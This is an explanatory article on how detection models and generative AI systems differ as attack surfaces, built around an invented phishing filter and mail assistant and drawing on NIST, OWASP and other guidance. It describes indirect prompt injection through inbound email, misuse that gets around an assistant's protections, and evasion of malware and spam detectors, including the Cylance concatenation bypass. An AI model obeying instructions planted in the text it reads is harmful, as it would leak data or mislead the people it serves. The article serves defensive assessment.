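# How detection models and generative AI differ as security attack surfaces

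## What detection models and generative systems expose to an attacker

Security teams assess two kinds of AI system. A detection model labels or scores an input, for example by marking a file as malware, a card payment as apparently fraudulent or an email as probable phishing (a message that impersonates a trusted sender to get money, passwords or access). A generative system produces something new, such as a paragraph, a block of code or a picture. Both learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same division, although some attacks work against both kinds.

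A hypothetical company receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 200 are phishing. A phishing filter, which is a detection model, scores every message before delivery. An AI mail assistant, which is a generative system, summarises mail in the same mailboxes, searches the company's files and drafts replies. An employee reads each draft before sending it. All figures in this example are invented, including the weights and scores that follow.

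### How a detection model reaches a verdict

The filter is trained on old email that people have labelled as phishing or harmless. Software turns each message into features, which are numbers that describe things such as whether the sender has written before, how old the linked web domain is, and which words appear. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize a loss function, which measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. Engineers usually test the model on labelled mail that they kept out of training, then use it on new, unlabelled mail.

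Logistic regression, one of the simplest detection models, shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the company's trained filter has a constant of −4 and three weights: 1.5 if the sender is new, 1.2 if the message asks for a payment, and 3 if it links to a domain less than a week old. A message with all three features has z = 1.7 and a score of 0.85. Without the link, z is −1.3 and the score is 0.21. If both messages are phishing, the usual loss for this kind of model (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label) is 0.17 for the first and 1.54 for the second, so the second would change the weights more if it were included in the next round of training. Real filters use far more features, and many use neural networks,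 which learn useful features during training, but the output has the same form.

The filter turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold, which somebody has to choose. At 0.8, it blocks the first message and delivers the second. At 0.2, it would block both, along with a good deal of harmless mail from new suppliers who write about payments. Administrators of Defender for Office 365, a commercial mail-protection product, make the same choice by picking one of four settings. According to Microsoft, the product's models identify phishing with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The standard setting takes more severe action when confidence is higher, while the most aggressive setting treats even low-confidence detections as if confidence were very high. More aggressive settings raise the chance of false positives, which are good messages marked as bad.

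### How a generative system produces text or an image

A large language model (LLM) also computes scores, but it uses them to write. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

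P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In a generative language model, the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so anyone who can place text early in the sequence can shift what comes later. Random sampling also matters to a tester, because the same request can produce a safe reply on one run and an unsafe one on the next.

Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, to illustrate the stages of training an LLM. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of raw internet text, which needs no human labels. They then train it further on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, they build a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward for adjusting the first. Much of the raw text comes from public sources that an attacker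 can write to. The company's filter has the same problem on a smaller scale if it learns from mail that outsiders send.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove it step by step, usually guided by a written description.

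Few employees use a model on its own. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide that security practitioners maintain, includes the principle that "the model is not the system". Most of what an attacker might want from the mail assistant is in the software around the LLM. That software begins each request with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and its limits. It may also keep a memory of earlier sessions. Tools, such as a calendar lookup or a function that sends email, let the application act on what the model writes. If the application can take such actions without a person approving each one, the system is an agent.

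The assistant finds company files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which OWASP AI Exchange breaks into five stages. The application collects source documents. It splits them into chunks and indexes each chunk, typically by an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. When a user asks a question, the application retrieves the chunks that match best and inserts them into the model's input, which the model uses to write an answer. The LLM doesn't need retraining when a file changes, but text from the files now enters its input, so anyone who can edit a file can edit part of that input.

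The LLM receives the system prompt, request, documents and memory as tokens in one sequence. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It allows prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in the model's input. The company's filter has no comparable weakness, because the words of an email can raise or lower its score but can't give it a different task.

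### Attack surface, and what an attacker can damage

NIST's security glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the filter, those points include inbound mail, the labelled archive and any button employees use to report a wrong verdict. The assistant adds the request box, the memory, the tools and every document the search can return.

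An attacker damages one or more of three properties, whose standard definitions are in NIST's *information security* entry. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. An attacker breaches the filter's confidentiality by submitting test messages and using the scores to work out whether a particular email was in the training archive. The assistant's confidentiality fails when a line from a salary file appears in a draft to a customer.

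Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and for an AI system it also covers the model's behaviour. A phisher who rewords a message until it scores below the filter's threshold violates the filter's integrity. Text in an email that causes the assistant to put a false bank account into a summary also violates the assistant's integrity.

Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker who adds mislabelled mail to the filter's training data can make the filter block so much ordinary mail that the company has to switch it off. An attacker can also send the assistant requests that force very long computations, which can slow the service for everyone and increase the bill.

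*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists eleven kinds of damage under these properties and matches each to the attacks that cause it. Evasion, the rewording trick above, causes two of the eleven: malfunction of the model and malfunction of the explanations that accompany its output. Prompt injection causes six, including leaks of internal data, corruption of that data and compromise of the whole system. These counts depend on how finely the guide divides its categories, and they don't measure how often the damage occurs. Still, the gap is about what one would expect, because prompt injection can change an answer, as evasion does, and can also reach the files and tools that an application has connected to the model.

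### One email through both systems

A clerk in accounts payable receives one of the day's 200 phishing emails. The sender poses as a regular supplier, claims to have changed banks, and asks the clerk to pay the outstanding invoice into a new account. The email contains no link.

The filter registers a new sender and a request for payment, computes the score of 0.21 from the earlier example, and delivers the message. A commercial filter would use more information. According to Microsoft, Defender for Office 365 applies machine-learning models to a message's header, body and links, and a separate component learns who normally writes to whom so that it can catch a stranger posing as a familiar contact. If such a component had recognised the impersonation, the administrator's settings would have determined what happened to the message. Microsoft's listed options include moving it to the junk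 folder, quarantining it, redirecting it to another address and silently deleting it before delivery. The product can also remove a phishing message from a mailbox after delivery. So a filter that outputs only a score can still cause company mail to be removed, and an attacker can exploit this by provoking a false positive on a genuine supplier's messages.

The clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and draft a reply to the supplier. The application fetches the email, retrieves the supplier's contract and some past invoices, and adds the system prompt. It sends everything to the LLM together, so the phisher's text and the company's contract are in the same input. The LLM returns a summary and a draft.

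Copilot, a commercial workplace assistant, follows much the same sequence. In a step Microsoft calls grounding, Copilot adds relevant material to the user's prompt, including text from emails, chats and documents, before the prompt goes to the LLM. Copilot can draw only on data that the signed-in user has permission to open, but in many companies even an accounts clerk can open a great deal. Microsoft stores the prompt, the response and citations to the sources behind it, and describes a log of interactions for auditing. Confidential text from a contract can therefore also end up in the chat history, which an analyst has to protect as well.

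For the invented company, the inventory looks like this:

| | Phishing filter | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Header, body and links of every inbound message; records of past senders | The employee's request, the system prompt, emails, retrieved files, earlier conversation |
| Stores | Model parameters, labelled training mail, scores, quarantined messages, employees' error reports | A search index of company files, chat history with prompts, replies and citations, an audit log |
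| Returns | A score and a verdict | A summary, an answer or a draft |
| Can trigger | Delivery, junk folder, quarantine, deletion, removal after delivery | File searches and saved drafts; anything further needs an employee to act |

The bottom right-hand cell is the most likely to change. If the company let the assistant send its own replies, the assistant would become an agent, and the phisher's email could lead to an outgoing message that no employee had seen. Product labels are little help in spotting this change. Microsoft uses "agents" for everything from simple prompt-and-response interactions to fully autonomous task execution, so an analyst has to find out which actions the system takes without approval.

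For either system, the analyst needs to know what data can leak, what the system may access, and how to check its output. The filter can leak facts about its training archive and its own parameters. It can read inbound mail and withhold it, and its verdicts can be marked right or wrong because each message either was phishing or was not. The assistant can leak whatever the application places in its input, which may be anything the clerk can open. Its output is harder to check because a draft reply has no single correct label to compare it with, and a false account number would not stand out in a well-written summary of the 9:12 email.

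## Deciding which kind of system is being assessed

Many products are harder to classify than the company's filter, which returns a score, and its assistant, which returns prose. A vendor can build a spam filter on an LLM or put several detection models inside a chatbot. An analyst who misclassifies a product will look for the wrong attacks, so classification comes before any testing.

### Separate attack lists for predictive and generative AI

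Vassilev and colleagues wrote one taxonomy for predictive AI and another for generative AI. Both group attacks by the attacker's goal and give each an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, that other documents can cite. Three of the goals are damaging availability, integrity and confidentiality (which the taxonomies call privacy). Both taxonomies also have a heading for supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a pretrained model before the customer obtains it.

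The index has 23 distinct identifiers. Only five appear under both kinds of AI:

- Data poisoning: inserting or altering training samples.
- Backdoor poisoning: planting a pattern during training, so that later inputs containing the pattern get the result the attacker wants.
- Targeted poisoning: corrupting the training data so that the model misjudges a few chosen inputs.
- Supply-chain model poisoning: tampering with the model itself before it reaches the user.
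- Membership inference: working out from a model's output whether a given record was in its training data.

All five concern training, which is what the two kinds of model have in common.

Ten identifiers appear only under predictive AI, including evasion, model extraction (copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it) and energy-latency attacks (inputs chosen to make the model slow and expensive to run). The eight that appear only under generative AI include direct and indirect prompt injection and the extraction of hidden prompts. A system can still be vulnerable to attacks listed only under the other kind. OWASP AI Exchange treats copying a model through queries as a threat to AI models in general, and the long computations that can slow the mail assistant do much the same damage as an energy-latency attack. Both lists are therefore worth reading when assessing either kind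 of system.

Misuse is a further goal that appears only in the generative taxonomy, with prompt injection as its one listed attack. In a misuse attack, the attacker gets around the protections meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, in order to exploit its abilities. For example, an employee might get the mail assistant to write a convincing fake invoice for use against another firm. No company data leaks and the service keeps running, but the assistant has been used to help with fraud. The filter has no comparable ability to exploit. A phisher might test draft emails on it to find one that scores low, but that is preparation for evasion, which the taxonomy already counts as an attack on integrity.

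Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For example, an LLM might sort customer emails into "satisfied" and "angry". An attacker can try giving it instructions, because it is an LLM, and can also try misleading wording, because it is classifying text. The taxonomy has no third category for such a system, so the analyst needs to consider the type of model and its task separately.

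### Working through the OWASP decision tree

OWASP AI Exchange provides a decision tree in which each question points to threats worth considering. One question is whether the model is generative. If it is, direct prompt injection applies when an attacker can write to the model's input and the output could cause harm. Indirect prompt injection applies when the application inserts untrusted content, such as a job applicant's CV, into the model's input. The mail assistant meets that condition whenever it opens an email from outside.

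Another question in the tree is whether the model does a classification task, such as detecting spam or fraud. If it does, evasion is a threat to consider, whether the model is predictive or generative. OWASP AI Exchange describes evasion as fooling a model into a wrong decision with data rather than instructions. This threat applies to the filter and would also apply to an LLM doing the same job.

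Most of the other branches depend less on the kind of model than on who trains it, who runs it and what goes into it. A company that trains its own model has to guard against poisoned data and tampering in its development environment. If a supplier trains the model, it may arrive compromised, and the customer's main defence is to choose the supplier carefully. Whoever runs the model has to stop attackers from altering it in use. An application that adds documents, memory or a system prompt to the input gives attackers something else to manipulate, and any database that holds this material can leak. Text output can carry malicious code into a web page that displays it. Every system needs protection against overuse that makes it unavailable or runs up costs.

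An assessor can skip some branches if their conditions don't apply. Membership inference matters only if being in the training set is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on criminal records. Model theft matters if the model is valuable intellectual property or is open to evasion, since an attacker with a copy can practise evading it unnoticed.

A threat can apply in theory and still not be worth treating. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. The patient supplies the input but normally has no reason to want a wrong answer, though one hoping for compensation from a restaurant might. A phisher, by contrast, can profit from any message a filter misses. In another of the guide's examples, the only concern about an LLM agent is that company data will leak, and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, so indirect prompt injection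 remains theoretical. That conclusion is safe only if the analyst is sure of having found every way data could get out. The guide mentions one that is easy to miss, a link or image address in the model's output with the stolen data written into it.

### A grid of models and jobs

Together, the question about the model and the question about the job form a grid of four cells. The company's two systems fit in this grid, as do a camera that opens a door when it recognises a face, a model that predicts when a pump will fail, an LLM that labels customer mail by sentiment, and a coding agent that writes programs and runs commands.

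| | Classifies an input | Does another job |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictive model** | Test for evasion. *Phishing filter; door camera* | Test for altered input data. *Pump-failure model* |
| **Generative model** | Test for evasion and prompt injection. *Sentiment-labelling LLM* | Test for prompt injection. *Mail assistant; coding agent* |

The analyst should test the pump-failure model for evasion, even though neither evasion nor prompt injection comes up on a strict reading of the OWASP AI Exchange questions, because the model returns a number of days rather than a class. Someone who tampers with a vibration sensor can still push the prediction in either direction. Vassilev and colleagues include models with numerical outputs in predictive AI and describe evasion as modifying an input to change a prediction, which covers tampering with the sensor.

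Whether the output can trigger actions also matters in every cell. OWASP AI Exchange treats this mainly as raising the impact of the other threats. A manipulated output might add an entry to a database or close a watertight door on a ship.

The answers for the six products don't follow the rows of the grid. All three predictive products act without anyone's approval: the filter quarantines and deletes mail, the camera opens a door, and the pump model can raise a maintenance order. Of the three generative products, only the coding agent does much by itself. The sentiment LLM just fills in a column of a report, and an employee still has to send the mail assistant's drafts.

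The definition of an agent doesn't depend on the kind of model, though people tend to associate agents with LLMs. OWASP AI Exchange describes a spectrum of agents, with a camera that opens a door at the simplest end. Systems further along also make plans, then run in loops, and those at the far end do all of this without human intervention. By that definition, the phishing filter is a very simple agent. It can only take actions from a short list that an administrator wrote. The coding agent can combine commands in ways nobody listed in advance, so its worst case is much harder to estimate.

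### Why one product can need several labels

The grid classifies models, but a product may contain several. OWASP AI Exchange describes a product that sends one request through a general-purpose model hosted by a supplier, a classifier on the company's own servers, and an embedding model the company has fine-tuned. It advises recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

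Suppose the supplier's LLM writes the mail assistant's summaries and drafts, the embedding model finds relevant files, and the classifier blocks requests that look abusive before they reach the LLM. An analyst who labels the product "generative" will test it for prompt injection and may stop there. But the classifier is a detection model, and an employee who wants the assistant to write a fake invoice can try to evade it by rewording the request until it gets through.

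The embedding model fits the grid poorly, since it neither classifies an input nor produces anything a person would read. It still affects the answer by determining which documents the LLM receives. An attacker who can add a file to the company's shared drive might word the file to match common questions about payments. Testing the LLM alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

Ownership follows the same division. The supplier trained the LLM and runs it, so the company needs evidence from the supplier that nobody has tampered with it. The company fine-tuned the embedding model, so it has to protect the fine-tuning data. The company also remains responsible for the application around the hosted LLM, including its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. OWASP AI Exchange suggests drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, then listing the components at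 each step and naming an owner for each component.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends versioning models, prompts, tools and thresholds together and retesting after a change, because a change to any of them can invalidate earlier test results. The labels can also go out of date, so they need to be versioned and rechecked in the same way. For example, if the company replaced the small classifier with an LLM to catch subtler abuse, that component would move down a row in the grid, and prompt injection would become a threat to it.

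### Whether the two kinds of AI face different threats

Kiribuchi and colleagues object to organising attacks by the predictive–generative split, because sorting by kind of AI and then by goal makes the NIST taxonomy repetitive. They have a point, since the 23 identifiers fill 36 lines of the index and the "prompt injection" entry takes up four of those lines. Model poisoning has three identifiers, which vary with the goal and the route. They also argue that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attack from different perspectives.

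Their alternative sorts attacks by technique, regardless of target or goal. It has eleven types: model extraction, gathering information about training data, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency attacks, prompt stealing, prompt injection, code injection, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. Adversarial fine-tuning means training a model further for a harmful purpose, such as removing its safeguards. Rowhammer is a hardware attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Prompt injection covers six of the NIST identifiers, and data poisoning covers five. Code injection and adversarial fine-tuning have no counterpart in the NIST index.

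The shorter list is easier to learn but less helpful for assessing a particular product, because the assessor still has to work out which of the eleven types apply. The guide does sort the research literature by type of data, type of model and attacker's capabilities. Some of the repetition in the NIST index is also informative. For example, prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, which gives a tester four outcomes to try for.

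Security teams may also come across MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it as modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's framework for ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS organises attacks by tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods), and links them to documented examples. It includes both evasion (AML.T0015) and prompt injection against LLMs (AML.T0051). In mid-2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entries for prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer, so ATLAS seems better suited to planning realistic test scenarios than to checking that an assessment is complete.

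OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes generative from predictive AI but holds that their threats largely overlap and differ mostly in the level of risk. Poisoning is generally a higher risk for generative models because their training data includes public text. Input leaks are also a higher risk, since prompts can contain company secrets and often travel to a supplier's cloud. Membership inference is a lower risk, which the guide rates "low to zero" for generative AI, although Vassilev and colleagues list it for both kinds. These risk ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The guide does treat prompt injection as new with LLMs, and notes that some defences differ substantially, mainly those that data scientists build into training.

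In a 2026 conference talk, *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, Garcia examined 16 threats from OWASP's material on LLMs and generative AI and found none that was unique to generative AI. In two catalogues of agentic threats, Garcia found that only 4 of 70 were specific to agents. Garcia is a security architect at the bank JPMorgan Chase but was speaking in a personal capacity.

That zero depends on the talk's definition of a match. Garcia counts a threat as old if it has an analogue in earlier AI systems, and traces the generative threats to familiar failures such as poor input sanitisation, weak provenance (not knowing where data came from) and insufficient confidentiality. Almost any attack on software fits one of those categories. The talk also defines data broadly, including prompts, model weights, outputs and logs. Even so, the definition doesn't cover everything, since data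 was the main route of attack for only 10 of the 16 generative threats.

The four sources would disagree less if they used "the same" in the same sense:

| Source | Two attacks are the same if | Evasion and prompt injection | Poisoning a filter and poisoning an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | They share an identifier, which can depend on goal as well as method | Different | Same for three kinds of data poisoning and for supply-chain model poisoning |
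| Kiribuchi and colleagues | They use the same technique | Different | Same |
| OWASP AI Exchange | They are the same kind of threat, whatever its size | Different: data against instructions | Same, but usually a higher risk for the LLM |
| Garcia | One has an analogue among older AI threats | Prompt injection is not new | Poisoning an LLM is not new |

It is more practical for an analyst to ask whether the same test would find both attacks and the same control would stop both. Poisoning meets this criterion reasonably well, because in both systems the analyst can check where training data came from and who was able to change it. Garcia recommends these checks among other controls, and they would protect both the filter's labelled archive and the files used to fine-tune an embedding model.

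Prompt injection and evasion need different defences. A phisher's email containing instructions for the mail assistant can have an accurate recorded origin and arrive unaltered, so a check for tampering would pass it. Limiting what the assistant can reach, which Garcia also recommends, would reduce the harm, but it wouldn't help a filter that gives a cleverly worded message a low score. Retraining the filter on reworded phishing, in turn, wouldn't stop the assistant from following an instruction. The two kinds of system are most alike in how they learn and least alike in how they respond to hostile input, and the five identifiers they share in the NIST index roughly fit this pattern.

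### How official guidance uses the split

NIST is building the distinction into its security controls. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of controls for information systems, and an overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to particular circumstances. Through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, NIST plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

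A draft outline from NIST (2026) shows how this will work for predictive AI. The team matches each attack in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have in place for a moderate-impact system, and adapts the selection to the specific use. Each entry in the proposed format cites the relevant attack identifier, so an analyst could go from "evasion" in a test report to the controls that address it without interpreting either document. The controls named so far include least privilege, vulnerability scanning and monitoring for denial of service.

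The outline uses two business scenarios: a system that predicts equipment failures and creates maintenance orders, and a system that screens job applicants. Both automate part of a workflow, but the outline puts them in the predictive volume and gives agents a separate one. NIST therefore appears to use "agentic" more narrowly than OWASP AI Exchange, which would probably count the maintenance system as mildly agentic. Organisations with several kinds of AI can combine overlays. The mail assistant in its component-by-component form would need the generative overlay for its LLM and the predictive overlay for its classifier.

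None of this is final. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, the latest overlay text there was still the January outline.

That update did change the project's name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, became COSIS, and "predictive AI" became "predictive SI". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so both sets of terms are now used for the same systems. Calling a spam filter "predictive SI" in a federal document does not mean it is more capable than before.

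NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three roles, as a system to protect, a tool for attackers and a tool for defenders. The company's filter has two of these roles, because it defends the mailboxes and needs defending itself. NIST has closed the public comment period and held three working sessions in April and May 2026, but it still lists the comments as under review.

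### The OWASP list of risks for LLM applications

The best-known list from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a sister of the AI Exchange, covers only generative AI. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published on 3 August, ranks the most critical risks for applications built on LLMs. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project says it tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

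According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. ReversingLabs, another vendor, reports that the project leaders chose this weighting so that a single unusual year of data wouldn't override the community's judgement, but a wide gap between belief and evidence could still move an entry.

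The last column below applies each risk to the company's phishing filter.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Does it apply to the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | No |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Somewhat: scores can reveal facts about training mail |
| 3 | Excessive agency (too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy) | 6 | Yes, if it can delete mail that nobody has reviewed |
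| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Yes, if any part of the model comes from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks others) | 10 | Yes, though a verdict costs little |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Only in the form of wrong verdicts |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | No |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | No, unless it searches stored embeddings |
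| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | No: a score can't carry code |

Six of the ten entries on the list also apply to detection models in some form, usually a milder one. This fits the AI Exchange's view of overlapping threats better than Garcia's count of zero. The list doesn't show whether LLM applications are riskier than detection models, because the team didn't collect incidents for detection models.

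Prompt injection kept first place even though, on incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the project's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers had found easier methods or if the databases recorded successful injections under their results, such as leaked data. An analyst can still test a generative system for prompt injection first, because of how LLMs work and what practitioners report, without claiming that the incident data supports the ranking.

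By contrast, Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Because the vote was weighted so heavily, misinformation rose only two places. Excessive agency rose three, and both the vote and the incident data indicated that damage is occurring where LLMs can use tools.

The project also divides systems in a way that resembles the grid's extra question about actions. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. The LLM list is enough for a first assessment of the mail assistant as long as employees send every reply themselves. If the company lets the assistant send mail on its own,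 the analyst will need both lists.

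## Testing how an attacker can mislead a detection model

An attacker evades a detection model by changing an input until the model labels it benign, without losing whatever made the input worth sending. More formally, the attacker starts with an object z, such as a malicious program or a phishing email, and looks for a transformation T that meets two conditions:

g(φ(T(z))) = benign, and T(z) still does its harmful job

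Here φ extracts the object's features and g is the model that labels them. The notation follows *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which notes that many earlier malware studies altered only the features. Such a study can show that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone could exploit it with a working program.

### Why programs and emails are harder to alter than pictures

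An image classifier reads pixels, so an attacker who has found pixel values that mislead it more or less has the picture already. A malware detector reads features such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls. Pierazzi and colleagues call the possible feature values the feature space and the real objects the problem space. There is usually no way to convert feature values back into a program, so an attacker may know exactly which values would fool the model and still be unable to build a program that has them. Inserting code to obtain one feature also tends to add others ("side-effect features"), which may make the model more likely to flag the program.

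Any attack on real objects has to respect four constraints, which apply to the phishing email in the clerk's mailbox as follows:

- Available transformations: the phisher can rewrite the text, but can't make a web domain older except by waiting.
- Preserved semantics: the email must still get the invoice paid into the wrong account.
- Plausibility: the clerk must still believe it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive steps that involve no machine learning, such as software that strips invisible text before the filter reads a message.

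The phisher can still evade the company's filter under these constraints. The filter gave the message with all three suspicious features a score of 0.85, above the blocking threshold of 0.8. If the phisher sends a friendly note first, the sender is no longer new and the score drops to 0.55. If the phisher lets the domain age instead, the score drops to 0.21. Either change gets the message past the filter without altering the wording of the request.

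Programs take more work to alter, but most of that work can be automated. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The altered apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average.

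### Outweighing the evidence

Suppose a malware detector adds up the weights of a file's features and flags any total of 2.0 or more. A malicious file scores 3.5, and each harmless-looking feature the attacker adds, such as a reference to a common software library, subtracts 0.25. Six additions lower the score to 2.0, which the detector still flags. A seventh lowers it to 1.75, and the file passes even though it still contains all the malicious code and the features that produced the original score.

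Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber did much the same to a commercial product in 2019. CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that they found strings the product's neural network associated with harmless software. Appending those strings to a malicious file was often enough to make the product classify it as harmless. The attacker didn't need to rewrite the malware or even have its source code.

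Reported success rates differ. The note gives a success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying they succeeded with all of the top ten malware for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Even at Cylance's 50% rate, an attacker with a handful of malicious files would expect to get some through.

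Cylance deployed a patch within days. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to put another layer of detection, such as a mail server or web proxy, in front of the product.

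### What the attacker knows about the model

The taxonomy from NIST (2025) sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can compute a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input number would change the model's output or loss. In the company's filter, the gradient of the total z is the list of weights, so a white-box attacker can see that the young domain has a weight of 3 and the payment request has a weight of only 1.2. White-box tests assume a lot about the attacker and are mainly used to find the worst case.

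A black-box attacker has only an ordinary user's access, so they submit variants of an input, observe the verdicts and keep the changes that help. NIST considers these attacks the most practical. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and sends the resulting input to the real system. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

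The Proofpoint case shows how a mail product can make a substitute easier to build. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to September 2019 exposed scores in email headers. By collecting these scores, an attacker could build a copycat model, learn from it what the product favoured, and write emails that scored better. (Copying a model is also a loss of confidentiality.)

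A message with a better score was not necessarily delivered. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the engine detects spam and that customers commonly use it with a separate scoring service. The weakness is still easy to look for in other products. An analyst assessing the company's filter would check whether a score such as 0.85 or 0.21 ever appears where an outsider can read it.

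### How a monotonic model blocks additions

In a monotonic model, increasing a feature can never lower the score. To make the toy malware detector monotonic, its engineers would forbid negative weights. Each harmless feature would then count for 0 instead of −0.25, and the malicious file's score would stay at 3.5 no matter how many harmless features an attacker added.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out when this protection holds. Write P ≤ P′ if the attacker's available changes can turn program P into program P′, and let f be the model's score. Evasion is impossible if

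P ≤ P′ ⟹ φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) ⟹ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

The left-hand step means that no available change lowers any feature, and the right-hand step means that the model is monotonic. Gimenez and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any detector resistant to a given set of changes can be written as some processing of the features followed by a monotonic model.

A monotonic detection model, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, resists added content only if that content can't lower any feature value. In practice, it often can. Adding code can't reduce the number of functions that a program imports. But many detectors also use histograms, such as the proportion of each byte value in the file's readable text, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding text made of other bytes. A monotonic model built on such features can't guarantee that added content won't lower its score.

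The company's filter is also vulnerable to deletions. All three of its weights are positive, so it is already monotonic, and pasting reassuring sentences into a phishing email wouldn't lower its score. The phisher got through by removing suspicious features. Similarly, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic classifiers held up better against insertions in malicious documents, but models trained to withstand both insertion and deletion were more robust against attackers who could do either.

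A monotonic model must also ignore genuine evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a backup program reads and encrypts every file on a disk, which adds 2.5 points to its suspicion score, and has four features that suggest it is harmless, worth −0.25 each. The original toy detector scores it 1.5 and lets it run, but the monotonic version scores it 2.5 and flags it. Raising the threshold to 2.6 would let the backup program run, but would also let through any malware that scores 2.4.

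### Recent measurements of malware detectors

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the protection and its drawbacks on Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app but could not remove anything.

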